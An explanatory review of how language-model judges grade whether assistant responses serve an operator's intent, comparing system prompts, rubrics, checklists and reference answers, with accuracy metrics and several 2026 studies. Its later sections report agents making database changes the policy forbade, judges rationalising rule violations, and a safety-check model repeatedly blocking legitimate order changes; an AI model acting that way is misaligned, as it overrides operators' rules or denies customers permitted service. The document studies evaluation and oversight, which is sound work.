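# What to show a language-model judge when it grades whether a response serves the operator's intent: system prompts, rubrics, checklists and reference answers

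## What a judge can be shown and how its accuracy is measured

A language-model judge is a language model that reads an AI assistant's response and returns a verdict or score. Developers use these results to compare versions of an assistant and decide which one to release. Often another company, the operator, deploys the assistant in its own product and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant receives before the user's messages. The judge then has to decide whether a response does what the operator wanted. How often it decides correctly depends partly on what else the developer shows it: the system prompt, a written grading standard, a list of checks, an example of a good response, or none of these.

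### From human graders to judges

Open-ended responses are hard to grade by program because, unlike multiple-choice questions, they have no single right answer. Many different emails could be good replies to the same complaint. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a response by its similarity to a reference text, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that such metrics fail on open-ended questions. People can grade the responses, but this is slow and expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which checks judges for consistency on 650 questions with six candidate answers each, estimates that repeating the exercise with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days.

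Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade responses to 80 two-turn questions and compared its choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. That result did much to establish the method, but the questions came from general categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and did not involve an operator whose wishes the response had to respect. Later users have seldom repeated the comparison for their own tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge validated it against human judgement.

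### Stated instructions and unstated intent

Sometimes a judge only has to decide whether a response obeys an instruction that the operator wrote down. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe such a case from OpenAI's own tests. The developer tells an assistant called HaikuBot to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and a user asks for three to choose from. The response passes only if it is a single haiku. The judge needs to see the instruction and be able to recognise and count haiku.

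The wider question of operator intent is whether the response does what the operator would have wanted, including in situations the instructions don't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold their models to this standard. In *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document on how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to determine "what falls within the spirit of the operator's instructions" and to consider what the operator would most plausibly want in situations the operator failed to foresee. In one of their examples, an operator demands formal English and a user writes in French. The instruction is ambiguous because the operator may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers speak other languages, or may have wanted English in every case. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), likewise asks its models to obey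 the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions, with default behaviour as a best guess where nobody has stated a preference.

An imaginary airline makes the difference concrete. In its system prompt the airline tells its assistant to help customers find, book and change flights, and to send refund requests to a web form. A user writes that there has been a death in the family and asks what the airline can do about a flight home this week. The system prompt contains nothing about bereavement. Consider three responses:

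- The guidance response offers condolences, explains how to book or change to the earliest flight, and links to the web form for any refund.
- The transfer response passes the user to a human agent.
- The refund response promises that the airline will refund part of the fare, and links to the web form.

The airline would accept the guidance response or the transfer response. It would reject the refund response, which commits it to a payment that nobody at the company has approved. But the refund response follows the written instruction by sending the user to the form, so a judge that checks only for obedience passes all three. To reject the refund response, the judge has to infer that an airline that routes refunds through a form probably wants its own staff to decide them.

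### What the judge reads in each condition

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, point out that general-purpose judges usually read the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer, and that the standard templates have no place for the system prompt. They compare a blind judge, which works without the material the response had to respect, with an informed judge, the same model with that material in front of it. In the airline case the developer has these options, singly or in combination:

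| What the developer adds | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The user's message and one of the three responses |
| System prompt | The message and response, plus the airline's instructions on bookings and the refund form |
| Rubric | The message and response, plus a standard for all the airline's conversations, such as "helps the customer and makes no financial commitment for the airline" |
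| Checklist | The message and response, plus yes/no checks: "Does it avoid promising money?", "Does it offer a next step?", "Does it link to the refund form?" |
| Reference answer | The message and response, plus the guidance response as an example of a good reply |

With nothing added, the judge has only its general knowledge. It can catch a rude or incoherent reply. Its general knowledge may suggest that airlines do not let chat assistants promise refunds, but it cannot tell whether this airline does, and the refund response looks generous and helpful. Kumar and colleagues report a similar real case. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant that had retrieved three relevant passages replied that the question could not be answered from them. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, one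 of which gave a price range per square foot, it flagged the error. A more capable judge may guess better, but it cannot detect a contradiction between two texts when it sees only one of them.

The system prompt shows the judge what this operator's assistant is for and where refunds go. It is also the text the assistant worked from. It contains no rule on bereavement because the airline never wrote one, so the judge must extend the instructions to that case. It can do this badly, for instance by treating "find, book and change flights" as a complete list of permitted actions and failing the transfer response.

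A rubric is a written grading standard that applies to many items and specifies what the judge should weigh and how strictly. The sample rubric above is enough to reject the refund response. The judge must still decide whether a transfer "helps the customer" and settle anything specific to the airline that the rubric's author did not think to include.

A checklist is a set of yes/no checks for one item or one kind of item. Each check is narrow, so the judge need not form an overall view of the response. Whoever writes the checks makes most of the decisions in advance and needs to have the right overall view. Under an all-must-pass rule, a response passes only if the answer to every check is yes. The sample checklist would then fail the transfer response for omitting a link that the airline doesn't care about. It would also pass a reply that invented a special bereavement fare, as long as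 the reply didn't promise any money back.

A reference answer is a response that the developer supplies as an example of a correct or good one. It conveys content, tone and length at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference answers particularly for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge. But one example cannot convey the range of acceptable responses. The transfer response looks nothing like the guidance response, and a judge that marks it down for that reason is anchoring, which means judging a response by its likeness to the reference. Kumar and colleagues found with news summaries that even a correct reference can mislead a judge in this way.

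OpenAI combines several of these materials. The judge Guo and Wolfe describe, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the whole Model Spec (OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour), the conversation with the response, and a short note on what compliance means for that prompt. They call the note a rubric, but it is closer to a checklist with one entry because it covers a single prompt. They write that the Model Spec should be enough in theory but that adding the note made the evaluation more accurate, though they give no figure for the gain. To test the notes, they wrote hypothetical responses to each prompt, had people label them compliant or noncompliant, and compared the labels with the judge's verdicts. When the two differed, a reviewer checked whether the fault lay in the note, the judge's interpretation of it, or the human label.

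### Counting a judge's errors

That last comparison is the usual way to measure a judge. Researchers collect responses, have people label each one good or bad, and count how often the judge's verdict matches the label. A false pass is a response that the judge accepts but people labeled bad, such as the refund response when the judge saw no system prompt. A false fail is a response that the judge rejects but people labeled good, such as the transfer response under the all-must-pass checklist. The common term "false positive" can mean either. Vaugrante and Hagendorff use it for a wrong answer that the judge marks correct, which is a false pass. Kumar and colleagues, who count flagged errors, use it for an error flagged in sound text, which is a false fail.

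Suppose people have labelled 100 of the airline assistant's responses, 60 of them good and 40 bad, and the judge returns these verdicts:

| Human label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Bad | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The judge is right on 57 + 16 = 73 of the 100 responses, so its accuracy is 73%, but it accepts 24 of the 40 bad responses. Balanced accuracy makes this weakness clearer by averaging the share of good responses accepted (57/60 = 0.95) and the share of bad responses rejected (16/40 = 0.40), which gives 0.675. A judge that accepted every response would have a plain accuracy of 60% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as chance.

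Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The judge passes 81% of the responses, and 60% of the human labels are "good". Two raters giving random verdicts at those rates would both say "good" on 0.81 × 0.60 = 48.6% of items and both say "bad" on 0.19 × 0.40 = 7.6%, so the agreement expected by chance is 56.2%. Kappa divides the observed agreement above that level by the maximum possible above it. With observed agreement of 73%, kappa is (0.73 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

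Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the best single number for choosing a judge, mainly because the alternatives change with the mix of good and bad items. If the airline's judge graded 1,000 responses of which only 20 were bad, and erred at the same rates as before, its accuracy would rise to 93.9% and its kappa would fall to 0.18, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.675. On one of the paper's own test sets, in which 8.3% of items were violations, one judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other items, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) even though it missed more violations, while the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

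They also show what a weak judge does to a comparison between assistants. If a share x of an assistant's responses is good, the judge will pass a share

pass rate = (share of good items passed) × x + (share of bad items passed) × (1 − x).

For the airline's judge, these shares are 0.95 and 0.60. An assistant with 60% good responses gets a pass rate of 81%, and an improved version with 80% good responses gets 88%. The pass rate rises by only 7 points when the real gain is 20, because the real gain is multiplied by 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. This factor is called Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

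Balanced accuracy treats false passes and false fails as equally serious, but an operator may not. An airline that has to honour a mistaken promise will mind a false pass more than a false fail. Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can also differ in which error they make more often. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure this with leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. For the airline's judge, it is 24 of 27 errors, or 89%. In their test, judges compared 600 answers to hard exam questions with the verified correct answers. Swapping the judge model changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. However, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, which leaves about 21 errors per judge, so a difference of about a dozen answers can produce a change that large.

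### Scoring one response or comparing two

All these measures assume pointwise judging, in which the judge reads one response and scores it or marks it as pass or fail. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one. Pairwise judging suits ranking assistants, and Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy adequate for it because its labels are naturally balanced. But the number of pairs grows quickly (six answers make fifteen pairs), and the order in which the answers appear can affect the result. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, it picked the same answer in only 65% of cases.

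Scoring one response at a time is noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times at a setting that allows some randomness, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Ties were also common, so the scores often failed to separate a better response from a worse one. To handle this noise, Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores on a 1-to-7 scale and count only 6 and 7 as compliant.

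Pointwise judging is still the natural way to grade for operator intent. A judge that has to choose between two responses will pick a winner even when the airline would accept both, as with the guidance and transfer responses, or reject both, as with two responses that each promise a refund.

### When people disagree about the right verdict

For many tasks, the human labels treated so far as the truth are only opinions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 people rate each sentence in one set for sentiment and 15 people rate each sentence in another set for toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance like kappa but handles many raters, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The judges' measured errors were larger on toxicity, where people disagreed more. On the seven-point scale, 83% of the judge designs missed the average human toxicity rating by more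 than half a point per sentence, compared with 3% for sentiment. Human agreement is also low on policy compliance, which is closer to operator intent.

Some of this disagreement is carelessness, which more careful graders would remove, but some arises because more than one verdict is reasonable. A fourth reply to the bereaved traveller might give good advice on flights but leave out the refund form. The omission may be harmless, because the user did not mention a refund, or it may be a lapse, because the airline wants refund questions to go to the form. A sensible grader could defend either verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what happens when graders must choose one. If the graders find both verdicts reasonable but choose "fail" out of caution, and the judge also rates both as reasonable but chooses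 "pass", the tally records a false pass even though the judge and the graders assess the response in the same way.

Their remedy is to let raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable and to compare the judge with those sets. The choice of labels affects which judge a developer selects. In the final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks and found that judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller labels.

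Operator intent, unlike toxicity, can be checked by asking someone, such as a manager at the airline who could say whether the missing form matters. A hired grader's label is a guess at that manager's answer, so a judge's score of 0.9 against such labels measures how well it matches the guesses, which may differ from what the airline wanted.

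## Hiding the requirements from the judge in instruction-following tests

Suppose two airlines deploy the same assistant. One lets it promise bereaved travellers a partial refund and the other forbids this, but the assistant promises the refund at both. The response is good at the first airline and bad at the second. A judge that reads only the user's message and the response sees the same text both times, so it cannot be right in both cases.

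Guessing does not help, because the judge passes the response with the same probability q at both airlines. It therefore passes a share q of the good responses and rejects a share 1 − q of the bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is (q + 1 − q)/2 = 0.5 for any q.

Kumar and colleagues built *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* around this argument, drawing on W. Ross Ashby's work in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Let w be the material a response has to respect (here the airline's policy), y the response, and a(y, w) the correct verdict. The judge sees some version of the material, h(w), which may be the full text, a summary or nothing. That version is adequate if, whenever two policies look the same to the judge, h(w) = h(w′), every response has the same correct verdict under both, a(y, w) = a(y, w′). So the judge doesn't need to see a history of the airline in the system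 prompt if no verdict depends on it.

A judge that cannot see the requirements can still draw on background knowledge. Knowing what airlines usually allow does not help it separate these two, but it does help with responses that nearly every airline would treat alike, such as a promise of free flights for life. Kumar and colleagues call this source of information partial and unreliable. It helps least when an operator has unusual wishes. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on judges that gather their own evidence, warns that when the facts are in neither the judge's input nor its knowledge, the verdict rests on prior assumptions and may penalise valid approaches that the judge does not know. The judge would therefore wrongly fail refund promises made for an airline that allows them.

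Judges that can't see the requirements also apply different standards from one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.77 when the prompt included the official grading regulation and 0.57 when it did not. Alpha measures agreement, not accuracy, but when judges give an essay different grades, at most one of those grades can be correct.

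### Checking claims with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues gave each judge the same items twice, once blind and once informed. The settings were the same both times, and the prompts differed only in the block that held the material. They ran their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times on each item and pooled the results.

The team also wrote down 83 predictions with numerical thresholds before running the tests. Of the 81 it tested, only 32 met their threshold, though 50 were right about the direction. Most of the plain contrasts between blind and informed judges held up, but attempts to predict results item by item from information theory failed or gave null results. The measurements therefore deserve more weight than the theory behind them. Outsiders cannot confirm when the team wrote the predictions, because it kept them in a private repository.

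The cleanest contrast uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced in *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). It combines existing datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. In one example from the paper, a model's summary of a broadcast interview about airline delays stated that some airlines blame weather and labour problems, and that experts disagree. The expert in the interview accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour one, so the interview does not support the summary, but a reader could not tell this from the summary alone.

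On a balanced sample of 1,100 claims, three judges working without the document had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. With the document, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, so even the lowest score with it was almost 0.19 above the highest score without it. The main judge's false fails dropped from 43% of the supported claims to 15%. Its false passes dropped less, from about 42% of the unsupported claims to about 26%, as implied by its false-fail rates and its balanced accuracies of 0.575 without the document and 0.795 with it.

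Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 costs about 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash per word read and 10 times as much per word written, yet its blind score was only 0.012 higher. A stronger model has more general knowledge and reasons better, but neither helps it much to work out what a particular interview contained. The comparison covers only three judges, all with similar blind scores, and Kumar and colleagues call the result a plateau rather than a proven ceiling.

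Newer judges can sometimes tell that something is missing. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a pipeline that prepared records of AI agents' work for judging. A software fault had dropped every tool call (an action the agent takes in another program, such as a search), which left 53 of the 60 judged steps blank. Claude Opus 5 was allowed to answer that it could not decide, and it mostly did so on the blank steps. It flagged only 2 of the 30 steps that contained errors, but flagged 20 after the researchers restored the calls. Four other judges often marked blank steps as wrong, including 7 to 22 of the 27 that were correct. A good judge may therefore abstain when it sees a gap in the record, but a missing system prompt leaves no visible gap, because the user's message and the refund response look like a complete conversation.

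Supplying the material did not always help much, either. When Kumar and colleagues' judge checked summaries of long documents, supplying the source improved its result only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because it could not make use of a source that long. On translations out of English, the share of errors found fell by 7 to 11 points when the source text was included. The result on long documents is more worrying for operators, because their system prompts can run to many pages.

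### What happens when a model acts on the judge's report

IFEval's prompts are closer to an operator's instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote its 541 prompts around 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as using no commas, writing entirely in lowercase or ending with an exact phrase. Kumar and colleagues had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, write 1,080 responses to these prompts, covering 1,664 constraints. The judge caught 37.5% of the violations when it had only a list of the kinds of constraint that might apply, and 77.9% when it had the actual instruction. Kumar and colleagues had predicted at most 35% with the list and at least 85% with the instruction, so this is one of the predictions that missed their thresholds.

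Developers often feed a judge's report back to the assistant so that it can repair its answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a loop:

1. A program checks the original response. Before any revision, 84% of the constraints passed.
2. The judge reads the response and lists the defects it finds. The blind judge sees the response alone, without even the user's request. The informed judge also sees the full instruction.
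3. The model that wrote the response reads the report and revises. It still has the full instruction. If the report lists no defects, the response stays as it is.
4. The program checks the revised response. The net change is the share of constraints that pass afterwards minus the share that passed before.

A program did the scoring because a second judge might share the first judge's mistakes and count them as improvements. For comparison, the model was also told to revise with no report in one condition and with the program's own list of failed constraints in another.

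| What the model received | Net change | Constraints passing afterwards | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge's report | −0.145 | 70% | 331 |
| Instruction to revise only | +0.025 | 87% | 56 |
| Informed judge's report | +0.038 | 88% | 64 |
| Program's list of failed constraints | +0.059 | 90% | 13 |

The blind judge's reports made the responses worse than the originals, and much worse than when the model reviewed its own work. The model fixed about as many constraints with a blind report (90) as without one (98), but it broke 331, six times as many as without a report. The judge had flagged 185 of these even though the response satisfied them. If a user asks for a reply in lowercase, a judge that hasn't seen that instruction may flag the missing capitals, and the model may then add them. The judge had not mentioned the other 146, which the model broke while making edits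 elsewhere.

The damage also grew with each round. When 300 of the responses went through the loop three times with the blind judge's reports, their pass rate fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. Acting only on the most serious complaint in each report reduced the damage by about 60%.

The informed judge's advantage over the bare instruction to revise is small, at 0.013. On the 300-response subset, the instruction to revise gained more in the first round (0.059 against 0.048), but after three rounds the informed judge was ahead, at about 92.6% against 89.9%. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the informed judge beats the instruction to revise on IFEval. The informed judge's weakness was false fails. In one run on the subset, its written reports wrongly flagged 52% of the constraints that the responses satisfied, according to an automatic keyword match.

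Judges that could see the requirements also made many mistakes in *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026). The judges received the instruction, the response and a list of every constraint, and had to say whether the response satisfied each one fully, partly or not at all. They labelled 77% to 86% of the constraints correctly, but a judge that always answered "fully" would have scored 85%, because 85% of the constraints were fully satisfied.

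### Hiding only the constraints

In practice, a judge usually sees the user's message but not the system prompt. To imitate this, Kumar and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite each IFEval request without its requirements on format, length, case, keywords and structure. The judge saw the rewritten request and the response, while the model revising the response still saw the full request.

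In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the name, location and year as labelled items. The response gives just those three items. A judge that sees only the question might reasonably find this too terse and ask for full sentences, and a model that complied could lose the labels the user requested.

On the 300-response subset, the pass rate fell by 8.0 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 11.9) when the model revised its responses using this judge's reports. The model broke 66 constraints and fixed 28. The pass rate would have ended 13.9 points higher if the model had received only the instruction to revise. In two repeats with new judgements and new revisions, the pass rate fell by 8.0 and 8.4 points. Seeing the request recovered a little of the loss, since the pass rate had fallen by 12.0 points on the same subset when the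 judge saw only the response.

This experiment is the study's closest match to a judge that lacks the operator's system prompt, but it was exploratory. The team ran it after the planned experiments, on one dataset, and used a model to strip the requests. IFEval's constraints are also arbitrary. A judge can't guess from a question about ice rinks that the answer must have fewer than 487 words, but it can often guess that an airline doesn't want its assistant promising money. A judge's background knowledge should therefore make up for a missing system prompt better than it made up for the missing constraints here, at least where the operator's wishes are ordinary. In the study's question-answering loop, where the blind judge had the question and lacked only the source text, the loss was too small to distinguish from the effect of revising without a report.

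Kumar and colleagues also varied how many of the constraints the judge saw. The net change was −0.120 with none of them, +0.042 with a random 63%, and +0.048 with all of them, so almost all of the improvement was already present at 63%. But the responses had only about 1.5 constraints each on average, and when a response has a single constraint, a random selection includes either all of the requirements or none. The 63% condition also presented the constraints in a different form from the full one. The results therefore don't establish that two-thirds of a system prompt is enough, and they are little guide to how well a judge grades when it reads most of a long system prompt but misses the paragraph on refunds.

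Blind reports also did harm when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge. They lowered the IFEval pass rate by 0.092, and by 0.080 and 0.120 in two repeats. Informed reports raised it by 0.071, and by 0.065 and 0.050 in the repeats. The bare instruction to revise had raised it by 0.059 on the same responses, so with this judge, too, the evidence that blind reports do harm is much stronger than the evidence that informed reports are better than no report.

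The results also depend on which model does the revising. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models complete and correct feedback from a program and up to eight attempts to fix their text. Average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%, with GPT-5.6 Sol at the top. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, the only two models that Kumar and colleagues used for revision in their IFEval loop, reached 75.8% and 43.2%. A stronger model would probably make better use of an accurate report. It might also ignore a complaint that contradicts its instructions, which would reduce the harm from a judge that can't see the requirements, but neither study tested this.

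### Separating the evidence from the standard

In IFEval, a response only has to follow the instruction. An operator's assistant usually has to follow rules, such as sending refund requests to a form, and also respect facts, such as the fare conditions on a ticket. Kumar and colleagues separated the two using *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses that models wrote from retrieved passages, with the errors marked by hand. The question about the cost of adding a second floor came from this collection.

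The experiment used 166 answers, 133 of which contained errors, and tested every combination of four factors, for 16 conditions in total. Three of the factors were whether to include the user's question, the source passages, and a typed list of requirements that defined what counts as an error. The fourth was whether the judge was a language model or a program built on a small model that checks whether one statement follows from another. The experiment measured each factor's contribution by its Shapley value, the average change from adding that factor across all possible orders of adding the factors.

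Giving the language-model judge the source passages raised its recall (the share of marked errors it found) by 0.322. Stating the requirements reduced false fails the most, by 3.59 wrongly flagged errors per error-free answer. Showing the question improved neither recall nor false fails. Adding the requirements barely changed recall when the judge had the passages (+0.015), but lowered it by 0.107 when the judge did not. In the airline case, a rubric against wrong information would make the judge more selective, but the judge would still need the fare conditions to recognise a wrong baggage fee.

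These figures are less secure than the ones from IFEval. The team's predicted ranking of all four factors was wrong, and it calculated the three-factor result afterwards. The false-fail figure rests on only 33 error-free answers. The recall figure depends on a small language model that decided whether each complaint pointed at a marked error. In a larger comparison on RAGTruth, the source raised recall by 0.263 under that method but lowered it by 0.028 under a stricter method based on overlapping quotations. A second model repeated the matching and agreed with 92% of the decisions for the blind judge and 96% for the informed one, but no person checked them. However, LLM-AggreFact's human labels also show that the source helps.

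When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge passages from a different question, false fails rose from 12.4 per error-free answer with no source to 20.9, whereas the correct passages reduced them to 7.5. An out-of-date system prompt, or one from another of the operator's products, could plausibly have a similar effect to the wrong passages. The judge kept 98% of its recall when it saw only the three sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the correct source, although false fails rose from 3.36 to 3.73. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false fails from 3.36 to 2.88.

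Giving the judge a clearer standard in the repair loop made it more accurate but did not lead to better responses. Kumar and colleagues asked the informed judge on IFEval whether the response satisfied every constraint in the instruction, instead of whether it was good. This reduced the false fails that had caused much of the damage in the loop. The judge wrongly flagged 40.5% of the satisfied constraints, down from 55.3%, and the model revised 228 of the 300 responses instead of 275. The net change was +0.055 with the stated criterion and +0.065 without it, a difference within the noise.

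That criterion was easy to write because every IFEval constraint is explicit and a program can check it. A judge asked the same question about the airline's system prompt would pass the refund response, because rejecting it requires inferring what the airline wants, which IFEval does not test.

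## Giving the judge the operator's policy in customer-service tests

IFEval's constraints leave little to interpret, but an operator's rules are often conditional. An airline may let one customer cancel and not another, depending on the fare, the date or the reason. Customer-service benchmarks test rules more like these. In tau2-bench, a language-model agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records in an airline's or retailer's database. A written policy states which changes the agent may make and under what conditions, much as an operator's system prompt would, and in some tasks the agent should refuse the request.

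*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used tau2-bench to compare the same judge with and without the operator's policy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks three times under each of four arrangements of safety checks, producing 2,160 conversations.

### A cancellation that the policy forbade

In one episode, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse. Instead it calls the cancellation tool, and the database records the change. The conversation ends politely. A judge that has read the transcript but not the policy passes the agent, which is understandable because the customer got what they asked for.

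The benchmark's scoring marks the episode as failed because the final database differs from the correct one. A simple program that Im calls the boundary evaluator also marks it as failed, by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened. Both methods need someone to work out part of the right answer in advance, and a deployed service usually doesn't have that for each conversation.

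Across all 2,160 episodes, the judge and the benchmark's scoring gave the same verdict only 56.2% of the time. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. Random variation in the judge's verdicts does not explain the gap, since the judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes when Im ran it twice.

To find out which verdicts were right, two people labelled 120 of the episodes. They read the policy, the transcript and the record of database changes, but saw no automatic verdict. For each episode they answered three questions:

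- Task correctness: did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse or redirect an illegitimate one?
- Policy compliance: did the agent avoid violating the policy?
- Database change: did the agent make a change when one was needed, and hold back when it was not?

The judge returned a single pass or fail instead of answering these questions separately, and Im compared that verdict with each of the three labels. The policy-compliance figures below can therefore count a correct verdict as a disagreement. Under the labelling guidelines, an agent that confirms a request correctly and then applies it to the wrong item has failed the task but complied with the policy. A judge that rightly fails this episode agrees with the task-correctness label but disagrees with the policy-compliance label.

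### Adding the policy to a small judge

The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini. Im ran it once with only the transcript and once with the full policy document added, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Im then weighted the results from the 120 labelled episodes to represent all 2,160.

Giving the judge the policy made almost no difference. Its agreement with the human labels on policy compliance was 0.672 without the policy and 0.671 with it. Agreement on task correctness rose from 0.584 to 0.622, a small gain but the only one of the three differences that Im could distinguish from zero. The human labels confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, and the judge passed all 11 whether or not it had the policy.

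Nearly all the judge's errors were false passes. On task correctness, Im reports a false-pass rate of 39.9% and a false-fail rate of 1.8% without the policy, and 37.8% and 0% with it. These are shares of all episodes, since each pair and its agreement rate add up to 100%. Human graders failed about 43% of episodes for task correctness, so the judge passed roughly 92% of those without the policy and 88% with it. Its balanced accuracy rose from about 0.52 to 0.56.

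The flat result on policy compliance is harder to interpret. A rule that called every episode compliant would have agreed with the labels 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did in either condition. A judge that passes nearly every episode will score close to that figure whether or not it has seen the policy. The 11 forbidden changes are stronger evidence that the judge didn't use the policy, though the sample is small.

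Shortened transcripts do not seem to explain why the judge passed forbidden changes. To save space, Im had cut each tool result to 600 characters and removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters, which affected the transcripts of 57 of the 120 labelled episodes. When Im restored the full text, the judge still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy and all 11 with it. GPT-4.1, the larger model of the same generation, passed 9 without the policy and 10 with it.

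The source document helped far more in Kumar and colleagues' claim-checking tests, probably because those judges had to compare one claim with one document. To catch the forbidden cancellation, a judge has to find the cancellation clause, identify its conditions, and search a long transcript for facts that meet them. The conversation in this episode never established that the conditions were met, so the judge also had to notice that this evidence was missing.

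### When the judge has both the rule and the evidence

A separate experiment supports the idea that the difficulty lies in applying a rule. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks for agents that operate email, calendars and other software, and 86 of them include rules against certain actions. In one task, a message asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a meeting, but the contact list has three people named Zhang. The agent breaks a rule if it writes to one of them without asking which is meant, and a program detects this from the agent's actions.

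Ye and colleagues then asked whether a judge could replace the program. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript, including every tool call, and the program's source code, so the judge had the exact rule. It missed 12 of the 27 violations that the program had found in the work of five agents. When they added the software services' complete logs, the judge missed the same 12 and also raised two false alarms on 50 clean cases. Two reviewers who did not know which system had flagged which case agreed with the program on all 12 misses.

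With nine more agents included, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations when it had the transcript and the code but not the logs. Ye and colleagues report that it sometimes rationalised the agent's actions instead of applying the rule. They used only one judge model for this test, so a stronger one might do better.

Their remedy is to have a program check every rule it can. Im's boundary evaluator supports this approach in customer service, since it caught all 11 forbidden changes without calling a model. But it only detects whether a change happened, and it missed 25 episodes in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Neither program would help with the bereaved traveller, because nobody has written a rule for that case.

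A model with the policy but too little evidence can make the opposite mistake. In some of Im's episodes, GPT-4.1 mini also served as a safety check. It read the policy and a shortened version of the conversation, then approved or rejected each database change before the agent made it. In one retail episode, it rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool result, but the software had cut the result off at character 800. In another, it rejected valid cancellation and return requests because it could not see that the customer had already proved their identity.

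These two episodes show how the error arises but not how common it is. Still, the same model approved forbidden changes when acting as a judge and blocked permitted ones when acting as a safety check. When a policy sets conditions, a judge needs both the policy and the records that show whether the customer meets those conditions.

### A stronger judge becomes too strict

Im then gave the 120 labelled episodes to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, again with and without the policy. The table shows the results for all three judges on full transcripts. The balanced accuracies are calculated from Im's published error rates, and the other figures are Im's own.

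| Judge | Policy shown | Agreement on task correctness | Balanced accuracy on task correctness | Agreement on policy compliance | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 0.604 | 0.54 | 0.680 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 0.615 | 0.55 | 0.671 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.617 | 0.57 | 0.667 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.615 | 0.57 | 0.666 | 10 | 3 |
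| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.737 | 0.73 | 0.599 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.580 | 0.63 | 0.460 | 0 | 40 |

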